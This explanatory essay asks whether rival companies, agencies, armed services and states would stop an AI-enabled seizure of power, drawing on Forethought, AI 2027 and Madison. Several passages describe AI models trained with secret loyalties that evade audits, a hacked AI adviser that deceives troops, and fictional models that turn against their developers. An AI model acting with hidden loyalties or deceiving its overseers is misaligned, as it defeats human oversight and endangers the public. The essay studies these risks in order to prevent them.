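# Whether rival holders of advanced AI inside one country would stop someone from seizing sole power

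## The possible rivals and what each controls

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power over a country by using artificial intelligence in place of the many human supporters that earlier plotters needed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers to use the weapons, officials to carry out the decrees and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. Forethought argues that sufficiently capable AI would let a leader replace them with systems loyal to one person, and that this could happen in an established democracy as well as in a dictatorship.

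A leader who doesn't have to persuade soldiers and officials no longer faces most of what stopped earlier coups. Courts and legislatures would still sit, but they depend on others to enforce their decisions. The main domestic obstacle left might be the other organisations in the country that run their own capable AI. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over, because different actors could keep each other in check. But it doubts that access will stay so even. Researchers disagree about whether rivals would stop a seizure of sole power, or whether the first to pull well ahead would take over or disable the rest. Much of that disagreement is about who controls what.

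Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those their makers have not released. Unreleased systems matter because the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them, and some may never leave (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI) can run the model without its maker's permission. A holder is a company, agency, armed service or regional government that can run frontier AI for its own purposes. A check is anything that lets one holder deter, expose, block or reverse another's seizure of power. A would-be sole ruler is a person who tries to take or keep unlimited power over a country.

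### Who holds frontier AI

As of December 2026, the leading companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Private investors paid for most of this work. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with the roughly $3.3 billion the US government put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

The companies' hold on compute is less secure than their hold on models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five laboratories were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. It puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory at 1 million and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, at 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere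 from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, some of which compete with them in AI. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google as well. By a separate count from Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Of the three leading laboratories, only Google DeepMind belongs to a company with an enormous stock of chips.

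None of these companies has soldiers. A company can hire guards for its buildings, but it has no public power to arrest or compel anyone. Its legal authority comes from property and contract, so it can choose its customers and set terms for them, within laws that a government may change.

Security and intelligence agencies have more legal power but, as far as anyone outside knows, no frontier models of their own. The American agency that matters most is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models (attack them in controlled tests). VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled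 back several. The NSA's deputy director said in August that it wants access to all models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), though the government's testing programme is voluntary.

The NSA depends on the companies for the models themselves. In April 2026 it was among about 40 organisations with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic also placed a handful of engineers inside the agency to help adapt the model, according to a Financial Times account relayed by Tom's Hardware. Not all agencies of the same government get the same access. The civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, had no access to Mythos and had lost more than a third of its workforce, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published two days after the first.

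An episode later in the year suggests how much expertise has moved to private firms. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA specializes in code-breaking and some of its best tools are classified, so it may have known more than it let on.

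Armed services control nearly all of a country's heavy weapons, but they too get their best AI from outside. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, traces the tools now on the military's classified networks to prototypes the companies agreed to build under those contracts, for uses from logistics to combat. Under the May 2026 *Classified Networks AI Agreements* of the War Department (the Pentagon's current name), eight companies agreed to put their AI on those networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not included because of a dispute over its limits on military use, according to Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*.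 For everyday work, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, describes ChatGPT and Grok joining Google's Gemini on the department's own platform.

The federal government owns some compute. The Energy Department has announced Solstice, which would be the largest AI supercomputer in its laboratories, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips are more powerful than H100s, so this count can't be compared directly with Epoch's. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, Solstice would have less than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

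Regional governments barely count as holders of advanced AI. No American state has trained a frontier model. But each state has police, prosecutors, courts and a legislature, and its governor commands the state's National Guard, a part-time military force, until the president calls it into federal service. California can also pass laws that bind the three leading AI companies, which all have their headquarters there. A region's ability to resist a seizure of power depends largely on the country's constitution. In a unitary country such as France, where most police answer to the national government, a region has few means of resisting.

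For the United States in late 2026 the position is roughly this:

| Kind of holder | Own frontier models | Own compute | Armed force | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Yes | Google and Meta own vast fleets; OpenAI and Anthropic rent | None beyond guards | Property and contract |
| Security and intelligence agencies | None known | Classified | Cyber units; some agencies have armed officers | Surveillance and investigation, under the president |
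| Armed services | None known | Some; companies supply much of it | Nearly all heavy weapons | Military command under the president, with limits on use at home |
| Regional governments | No | Little | Police; National Guard unless the president takes it over | Own laws, courts and prosecutors |

The organisations that build the best AI have no soldiers, and most armies and other armed organisations rent their AI. An army or a state government could rely less on its supplier by downloading an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the weights, and running it on its own machines. That model would be somewhat weaker, about four months behind the best closed ones according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

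Not every country divides these resources as the United States does. China also has private AI companies and a large army, but Segal sees little question that the Communist Party commands both the strategy and the companies' efforts. The number of holders there is a poor guide to how many could act against the leadership.

### Who might try to take power

Forethought considers heads of state, leaders of AI companies or projects, and military officials the most likely people to stage an AI-enabled coup. Each group starts with different resources and would face different rivals.

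A head of state formally commands the armed services and the security agencies, so two of the four kinds of holder start out at least formally on the ruler's side. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis, and the head of state presses for them to obey the commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. A head of state could also seize power more slowly, using loyal AI across the government for surveillance, censorship and targeting opponents. The rivals outside the chain of command are the companies and the regional governments. Soldiers and officials whom machines have not yet replaced might join them.

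The head of an AI company controls excellent AI but no armed force. Forethought's main worry here is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its user but works for somebody else. A chief executive whose engineers were mostly AI systems could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on to its successors, including, eventually, systems bought by the military. A company leader might also break into existing military systems, or have AI design new weapons and build them in secret. This person's rivals are the entire state and all the other AI companies. The other companies matter particularly because a government with weaker AI than the plotter's may be unable to find a hidden loyalty that a competitor close to the frontier might detect.

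A commander has troops but lacks an AI laboratory and the political standing of a head of state. To seize power, a commander usually has to keep other forces from intervening. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could do this. A commander's rivals are therefore the other services, the head of state, and whichever companies supply the AI.

One person can also combine these three roles to some degree. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government puts frontier AI development and compute under a single authority in 2030, and the official in charge replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them plant secret loyalties in the military's drones and tanks, then surrounds the White House. He is part company leader and part commander, and no other AI project in the country is strong enough to detect what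 he has done.

### What a rival can do

A rival can deter an attempt to seize power, because a plotter who expects to fail will probably not try. Expectations matter a lot in ordinary coups too. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A rival with good AI therefore deters a plotter only if the plotter believes the rival would use it.

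Exposure means finding the plot and telling people who can act on it. The NSA could do this through its testing of unreleased models, and a competing company could do it through its technical skill. But preparations may take place where outsiders do not look. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate power undetected with AI that it uses only internally. The NSA is also poorly placed to expose a plot by the president, because it reports to the president.

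The most natural way for a company to resist is to refuse service. A developer can withhold a model, its updates or the engineers who maintain it, and the owner of a data centre can withhold compute. Customers can lose access to rented AI quickly. Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday in June 2026 that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Anthropic had pulled back the model because the White House imposed export controls on the company, so this was not a case of a company defying the state. Refusal is also less effective when the customer has other suppliers, and the War Department explicitly aims to avoid depending on any single vendor. If the customer already has the weights and the chips, a refusal may come too late to matter.

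As a last resort, rivals could resist by force or by cyberattack. Only the armed services could use much force, since police and National Guard units are far weaker. More holders could attempt cyberattacks, though nobody knows how well these would work. Senator Mark Warner said in June 2026 that the NSA's director had described Mythos breaking into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. According to Defense One, an American official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Testers with permission have a much easier task than a company trying to halt a coup from outside. Cyber resistance could become more effective if armies came to rely on autonomous weapons, because an attacker with far better cyber skills might then disable some of them and take control of others. Forethought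 describes that attack as a way to stage a coup, but a rival with the same skills could use it to stop one.

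## The case that rivals would keep one another in check

People who expect rival holders of AI to restrain one another usually borrow the argument from James Madison. In *The Federalist 51*, published in 1788 during the debate over ratifying the American constitution, Madison set out how to keep the legislature, the executive and the courts from taking over one another's powers. He didn't think written limits would be enough, and he didn't want to rely on politicians being good people. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote, and he proposed giving those who run each branch the means to resist the others and a personal reason to do it.

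Branches of government can keep one another in check only under certain conditions. Each branch must have what Madison called "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches. They should not depend on the other branches for their salaries, because a judge whose pay the legislature controls is independent in name only. Officeholders must have something to lose when their office loses power, and they must have means of defence proportionate to the danger of attack.

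Madison thought the legislature would naturally dominate in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses, elected in different ways, and to strengthen the executive. The obvious way to strengthen the executive was an absolute veto over legislation, but he was wary of this because the executive might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in an emergency. Both worries also apply to an AI company's power to cut off a customer.

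Today's holders of AI meet Madison's conditions unevenly. The AI companies choose their own leaders, who could lose their fortunes and positions if a sole ruler took over the company. But the president appoints the heads of the NSA and the armed services, so these institutions are much less independent. The companies are financially vulnerable, however. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on rented compute, and a company that came to earn most of its revenue from the government would depend on it as a judge depends on a legislature that controls his salary. Madison also counted on the American states as a second set of governments that could resist the federal one.

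Madison regarded all of this as a backup. He wrote that the main control on a government was its dependence on the people. Dean Ball (2026), who works on an OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, worries in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that AI could remove this dependence. Like Forethought, Ball thinks machines could replace soldiers and officials. He adds that data centres could supply the revenue that governments now raise by taxing people's work. If Ball is right, Madison's backup would have to become the main control on government.

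Ball wants a balance of power in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest", but rejects spreading AI as widely as possible because a single malicious person could then harm thousands of others. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), takes a similar view in *Our principles*. He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralized way, and he strongly prefers the second. By that standard, three laboratories that restrained one another would still be too few. OpenAI would also be one of the powers in any such balance, and its public support for the idea is weak evidence of what it would do with a long lead over its rivals.

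### Exposing a plot

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out in more detail how competing projects could make a seizure of power harder. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some proposals would merge the American projects trying to build it, or close all but the leader. Merging them would change how fast the projects race and how well they protect their model weights, but Forethought's main worry is that a single project would have more power than any one of several competitors, and that fewer outsiders could restrain it.

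Competing projects employ people who can recognise misconduct in an AI system, and the projects gain by exposing it. Suppose an army buys a model to direct its drones, and the head of the company that made it has trained it to take his side in a constitutional crisis. The army's testers lack the skill to notice. Researchers at a second company, which wants the contract, examine the model and find that it treats orders differently when the chief executive's interests are at stake. They tell the army, which grounds the drones. In a country with a single AI project, the only people able to run such tests might work for the man who had the model trained to be loyal to him. Forethought adds that competition gives companies a reason to prove that their systems serve the public and not their makers.

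An experiment suggests that rivals would find it hard to detect hidden loyalties in one another's models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open-weight models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behave normally. They audited the models by prompting them and reading the answers, which is often all that a competitor can do. Auditors who didn't know whom a model favoured could barely tell it from an ordinary one. Knowing the name helped, but they still missed the loyalty most of the time. Checking the training data worked much better.

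However skilled a competitor is, it doesn't normally see another company's training data, so the army would have to demand the data when it bought the model, or a law would have to require the company to share it. An army that held the weights could also let the competitor study the model's internal workings, and Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which researchers uncovered hidden aims this way. A leading company would have far stronger AI to help it search than those researchers had, though the plotter would also have strong AI to help hide the aims.

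Finding secret loyalties before a coup matters because a plotter may need to control only a small share of a military's AI. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson says that a tenth could be enough if the other nine tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A second company could therefore supply drones that were free of secret loyalties but did nothing to stop the coup.

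### Keeping opponents supplied

Companies that compete have to sell strong models soon, because their customers can go elsewhere, while a project without competitors could keep its best AI to itself. Forethought expects competition to leave everyone outside the AI industry much better equipped, including the people and institutions that would have to oppose a seizure of power.

This matters most when an elected leader dismantles a democracy step by step. The struggle tends to be long, and the leader can suffer setbacks. Davidson told AXRP that in Venezuela, opponents jailed the head of state for a while before he returned, won re-election and ended up an autocrat. A leader who had powerful AI and could deny it to the opposition would have a big advantage in such a struggle.

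If a president began moving money and troops without the legislature's consent, the legislature's investigators might use one company's AI to read thousands of contracts and orders. The president could then pressure the company into ending the service. If a second company sold a comparable model, the investigators would lose perhaps a week switching to it. Otherwise, they would have to go back to reading by hand, while the president's staff still had AI to draft more orders.

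Competition has less effect on a company that is far ahead. It only has to sell something better than the next best product, and can keep a much stronger model for its own use. Stix and colleagues' warning about systems that companies use only internally applies here, because the public could have a good choice of models but none close to the best one. A second supplier also helps little if the president can put the same pressure on both.

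### Staying separate from the state

The third part of Forethought's argument is that a government's attention is limited. There is only one president, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each can work with the White House. A single project would probably get the most money and other resources from the government this way, and it would lose the most independence. Several projects would leave more centres of power outside the government.

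Suppose a president wants a model that will follow his orders even when they are illegal. The director of a single national project, who owes the job to the president and talks to his staff every day, would find it hard to refuse. If there are three companies instead, the president has to approach people who owe him less, and anyone who refuses can tell others what he asked for. But he needs only one company to agree, and having more companies raises the chance that one will.

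Segal argues that the United States needs a predictable balance of power between AI firms and the state, but doesn't have one yet. His example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was still supporting American operations in Iran. Anthropic's refusal shows that private ownership gave it some independence. But the penalty would make other companies more hesitant to refuse, and Segal reads it as an apparent attempt to intimidate them.

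### What rivals do to a leader's character

Rivals might also affect whether anyone wants to seize power. Some critics of centralization compare a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to dominate others and corrupts even people who mean to use it well. With AGI, the corruption would have ordinary causes. Most people have some selfish or cruel wishes, and they behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. A person powerful enough to ignore everyone else no longer feels this pressure. Subordinates also stop delivering bad news, and a position like that attracts people who will do unpleasant things to get it.

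Several projects of similar strength would still face some pressure to behave well. If one behaved badly, the others could refuse to deal with it or with anyone who kept helping it. Their customers, who would have good AI of their own, could demand evidence that the systems they bought had no hidden loyalties. The critics also object to a single project because, even if its leaders were kind, everyone else would live at their mercy, as a slave does under a benevolent master.

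The argument about character draws on ordinary experience of powerful people. It is plausible, but a very small group might not put much pressure on its members. Three or four leaders who meet often and have similar interests could find it easier to excuse one another than to punish anyone.

### Would good rules do the same job?

A supporter of a single project could reply that the right rules would make rivals unnecessary. Forethought considers several such rules. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Rules could also stop it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media, and make it disclose what its AI can do. These rules might greatly reduce the concentration of power, but Forethought doubts that they would last. A competing company has to sell good models to survive, but a single project would do so because of a policy,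 which people can reverse. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop such a project from ignoring its rules once it became powerful enough, and Madison had the same doubt about written limits.

Forethought calls its paper a rough research note, however, and says it is very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on its estimate that the chance of AI systems escaping human control with disastrous results is below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was much higher, and that a single careful project would reduce it, could accept everything in the paper about coups and still want one project. Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

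Even if the guess is right and several projects would be safer than one, they could still fail to stop a determined plotter.

### Spreading power beyond the AI companies

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a wider set of rivals, with power divided among people, the state, businesses and AI systems in what it calls a Madisonian architecture. It counts some AI systems as a separate group because people and organisations already have to plan around what these systems do, and it does not claim that the systems are conscious. It distinguishes five kinds of power: economic resources, control of information, influence over how people interpret it, recognised authority and physical force. The paper argues that policy should keep any one group from dominating.

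Under their plan, private, public and open-source AI would develop side by side. Communities could refuse to allow particular AI systems in their area. If the law gave an AI system authority to make decisions, that authority would expire unless someone renewed it. Independent bodies could demand evidence from whoever deployed AI and punish violations. Some decisions, such as criminal sentences, might be off limits to AI.

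The proposal for public AI would help the legislature in the earlier example. If both companies gave in to the president, investigators could still run a model on public machines, as long as the legislature controlled those machines. The Energy Department's planned supercomputer wouldn't meet that condition, because the department answers to the president.

The plan is less helpful on attempted coups. Many of the checks that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list are everyday influences, such as lobbying, political donations and consumer choice, which would do little against a leader who already controlled the army. They themselves expect states to regain the advantage in physical force during a crisis. They also treat businesses as a single group, which leaves open whether one AI company would restrain another. They warn that organisations attempting this sort of divided governance can keep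 adding committees that decide nothing.

### If AI can copy itself

Madison's scheme relied on people being unable to do much alone. An ambitious politician has to recruit others, who have ambitions of their own and may refuse, quarrel or reveal the plan. Recruiting also takes time, and rivals can see it happening. AI doesn't have these limits. With enough chips, a company can run a huge number of copies of one model, and the copies can share what they learn and work towards the same goal. Someone seeking sole power could build an organisation the size of a ministry without hiring anyone who might object. Rivals would have to notice every such attempt with fewer warning signs.

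Copying could also weaken the separation between branches of government. If the president's staff, the legislature and the courts all relied on the same model, its maker could give them all the same hidden bias, and none of them would then be truly independent.

Defenders of rivalry sometimes reply that identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a rival who found a way to disable one could disable them all. They add that copies that ran separately for long enough would start to behave differently and might divide into factions, as people do. These arguments offer some reassurance, but not much, because only a rival with skills close to the plotter's is likely to find the weakness, and there is no particular reason to expect copies trained to obey one person to become disobedient over time.

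A better reply is that the rivals can copy their AI too. A second company could use a vast number of copies of its own model to search for hidden loyalties, defend networks and help the legislature's investigators. Each copy needs chips, and nobody has an unlimited supply. Epoch AI's rough estimates put none of the three leading laboratories far ahead of the other two in compute. A plotter who wanted many more copies than everyone else would have to get more chips, and the owners of the data centres might notice or refuse. Madison's condition was that the means of defence should match the danger of attack, and machines can meet it as well as people can.

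This reply assumes that the rivals' AI is roughly as good as the plotter's. If one holder has a much better model, copying it multiplies the advantage. Forethought suggests ways to keep other projects close behind the leader, much as Madison wanted to strengthen the weaker branch. A government could require the leading project to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one (effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips). Forethought thinks such measures, if governments carried them out well, could make it very unlikely that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to overcome all its opponents combined.

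The measures would work best against a company leader, since the government would have good reason to enforce them. A head of state planning a coup with the leading company's help would probably let them lapse.

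## The case that the first to gain a large lead would remove the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one project dominate the world, in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks the chance of this depends largely on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took decades, competitors would have time to copy each advance. If it took days or weeks, the leading project might finish before the next one had started.

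Beating the armed services, police, courts and other companies within a country might take a smaller advantage than beating a foreign rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence before it could give one country dominance over a nuclear power. An AI company has no nuclear weapons, and generals could hardly threaten to use theirs on their own capital. Domestic rivals also buy chips from the same suppliers as the leader and live under the same laws. The leader might therefore get a rival's data centre through a purchase or a government order, whereas a country could only get one from a foreign rival by war.

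### Why there may be fewer rivals

Forethought expects the number of frontier projects to shrink, partly because training keeps getting more expensive. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and says data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Developers have to spend most of this money before the first customer pays, while serving one more customer costs little, and industries with costs like these tend towards monopoly.

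So far, rising costs haven't reduced the number of companies at the top. When Forethought published its paper in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The same three are still ahead. A financial crash might change this faster than rising costs. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those of the railroad era could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Companies that rent their compute and depend on investors would be especially vulnerable.

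Forethought's second reason is that AI may speed up AI research. If AI can do the researchers' work, better AI produces further improvements sooner, and the first project to reach this point might quickly leave its competitors far behind. There are signs that this speed-up has begun. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from these figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's competitors may be speeding up just as much, so these figures don't show that it is pulling away.

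A government might also merge the projects deliberately, to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and foreign states or to pool the companies' compute. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Forethought thinks merging the projects could create a lead of many years.

### What a national project would do to its own country

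Katzke and Futerman argue that if the United States raced China to build superintelligence, the national project would endanger the democracy it was supposed to defend. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who favour a race assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage over every other.

But only a few people in that country would control the system. They might run a company, direct the national project or belong to the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman reason that if the AI could defeat China's armed forces, these people would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of America and could stage a coup much more easily. A race would add to the danger, because the project would have to work quickly and in secret, without the public having any say. Democracy would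 then survive only if those few people were well-meaning and competent.

Katzke and Futerman borrow the assumption that superintelligence would be this powerful from supporters of a race, without trying to prove it, and work out what follows. But an advantage over China might not give anyone power at home. It might consist of better missiles and submarines under the command of thousands of officers, none of whom could take over Washington alone. A few people gain the same advantage at home only if the AI obeys them, so Katzke and Futerman want any such system to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions.

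### How a leader could extend a lead

According to Forethought, a leader could turn a temporary advantage into a longer one by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects.

A company with the best model can earn more from it and spend the money on chips. Chip factories can't quickly increase production, so the leader's extra purchases leave fewer chips for its competitors. If the leader also owns data centres that competitors rent, it can decline to renew their contracts.

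The leading company could lobby for safety rules that stop smaller competitors. It might tell legislators that models as strong as its own are dangerous, and that only developers with very expensive security should train them. Both claims could be true, and nobody could easily tell whether the company wanted the rules to protect the public or its own position.

Sabotage could slow a competitor even when most attacks fail, because the competitor has to spend time and compute on defence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes this happening between an American and a Chinese project. American cyberattacks, and Chinese precautions against them, at first slow the Chinese project by about 25%. A few months later, when the Americans have better AI, the slowdown is 40%. These figures are guesses about two countries, but a leading company could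 extend its lead over a domestic competitor in the same way.

### Absorption and neutralization

Absorption means taking over a rival's AI, compute or staff by law, purchase or force. Neutralization leaves the rival in existence but unable to act, for instance because it has lost its chips, contracts or networks. Neutralization is often easier, because the leader only has to cut off the power to a rival's data centre, not get it working under new management. It can also be harder to notice. A country might still have five AI companies with offices, websites and customers when only one of them could do anything about a coup.

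The table lists the main routes, roughly from the most lawful to the least.

| Route | Type | Is it lawful? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a rival's best staff | Absorption | Generally | The rival, then the industry |
| Buying a struggling rival | Absorption | Usually, if regulators approve | Everyone |
| Buying up chips and data-centre space | Neutralization | Usually | Suppliers, then rivals trying to buy |
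| Lobbying for rules that rivals can't meet | Neutralization | Generally | Everyone sees the rule, but not always the motive |
| Cancelling a rival's government contracts or permits | Neutralization | Often disputed | The rival and usually the public |
| Ordering a rival to give up its compute | Absorption | Often disputed | Everyone |
| Sabotage | Neutralization | No | Possibly nobody |
| Sending troops into data centres | Either | No, unless emergency powers allow it | Everyone |

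A would-be sole ruler would probably start with purchases and new rules, which are public but give rivals little to denounce. Sabotage is illegal, but a failed training run can look like bad luck or bad engineering. Troops at a data centre would alarm everybody at once, so a careful plotter would send them only when the remaining rivals were too weak to respond.

A plotter could also deceive people into not resisting. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but most of its personnel use the same one because it is the best. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone that a coup has broad military support and is already over, so the other units don't fight even though they are still armed. Forethought notes that ordinary coups often succeed in a similar way, by making success look inevitable.

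### Why rivals might let it happen

Most of these steps hurt one rival and help another. Suppose the leading company reserves most of next year's chips. Its three competitors complain, but the chip maker replies that the leader paid more. Congress then passes a security law that the smallest competitor can't afford to follow, and the other two hire its researchers. Later the government cancels a contract with one of the remaining competitors after a dispute, and the last one gets part of the work. By the end the leader has one competitor, which has gained from the other two's losses. None of these events would persuade a general to disobey orders or a board of directors to risk its company.

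A head of state could use existing laws in much the same way. Governments often have powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Forethought warns that with cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce the law thoroughly against opponents and leave supporters alone. An AI company that opposed the leader might face inspections of its taxes, building permits, visas and safety reports in the same month. Each inspection could be justified, and the company's lawyers would have to answer them one at a time. Forethought adds that a leader with exclusive access to excellent AI could use it to find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on power while plausibly denying the intention.

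In another of Forethought's scenarios, the state reacts too late. A company automates its research, replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge network of factories and general-purpose robots. The government decides that the company has become a monopoly and tries to break it up. Up to this point, an outsider would see an extremely successful business. The chief executive then orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which attack military and government officials.

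Someone with the power to remove every rival might not want to use it. Bostrom gives the example of the United States, which had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But the fear that somebody worse will take control could push even a fairly decent person to take it first. In *AI 2027*, some executives tell themselves that they must move first because the president may soon order the AI systems to be loyal to him. The president, if tempted, can tell himself that nobody elected the chief executive who controls the AI.

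### How the companies merge in *AI 2027*

The forecast *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and places the other American companies three to nine months behind it. In February 2027, the president considers nationalizing OpenBrain but holds off because his advisers from the tech industry think this would ruin a valuable company.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the White House has a plan by August to seize the other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead over China is threatened. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The plan relies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that the Pentagon has since threatened to use against Anthropic, according to Platformer. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a seizure to be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted,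 but suggest that the government might buy them off.

In October a whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's newest model is working against the company. The government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the project, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model, whose successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer but weaker model, and the Chinese project starts to catch up.

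To protect the American lead, the president negotiates with the other companies. Their leaders want to keep their power and don't trust OpenBrain to be careful, so they agree to a merger that gives them a role in the project. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The competitors accept token payments and don't sue, and many of their staff move to OpenBrain.

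The old rivals still restrain one another after the merger. The new committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Some members fantasise about taking over the world, but those who might try it worry that their allies or the AI would betray them. All members must approve changes to the AI's rules, and each can read the others' conversations with it. Before the 2028 election the committee gives both major parties equal access to the AI, partly because a member might tell the public if access were unequal.

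Absorption therefore doesn't have to end all resistance. But a committee of ten to twenty people has replaced six separate companies, and no outside American company can now use AI of similar strength to check its work. Committee members who have thought less about superintelligence also become less important than the others, because they accept titles and powers that will matter less within months.

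### What the forecasters have revised

The dates in *AI 2027* have changed more than once. A note from November 2025 explains that the forecasters had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median estimate for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

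By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought the original date might be about right. They estimated that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They published in a hurry and warned that their models might contain mistakes, but doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

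*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, shares several authors with *AI 2027* but recommends almost the opposite of a merger. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. It also describes *AI 2027* as a prediction that the race would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and the second ending is presumably the merged committee.

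### What a leader might fail to take

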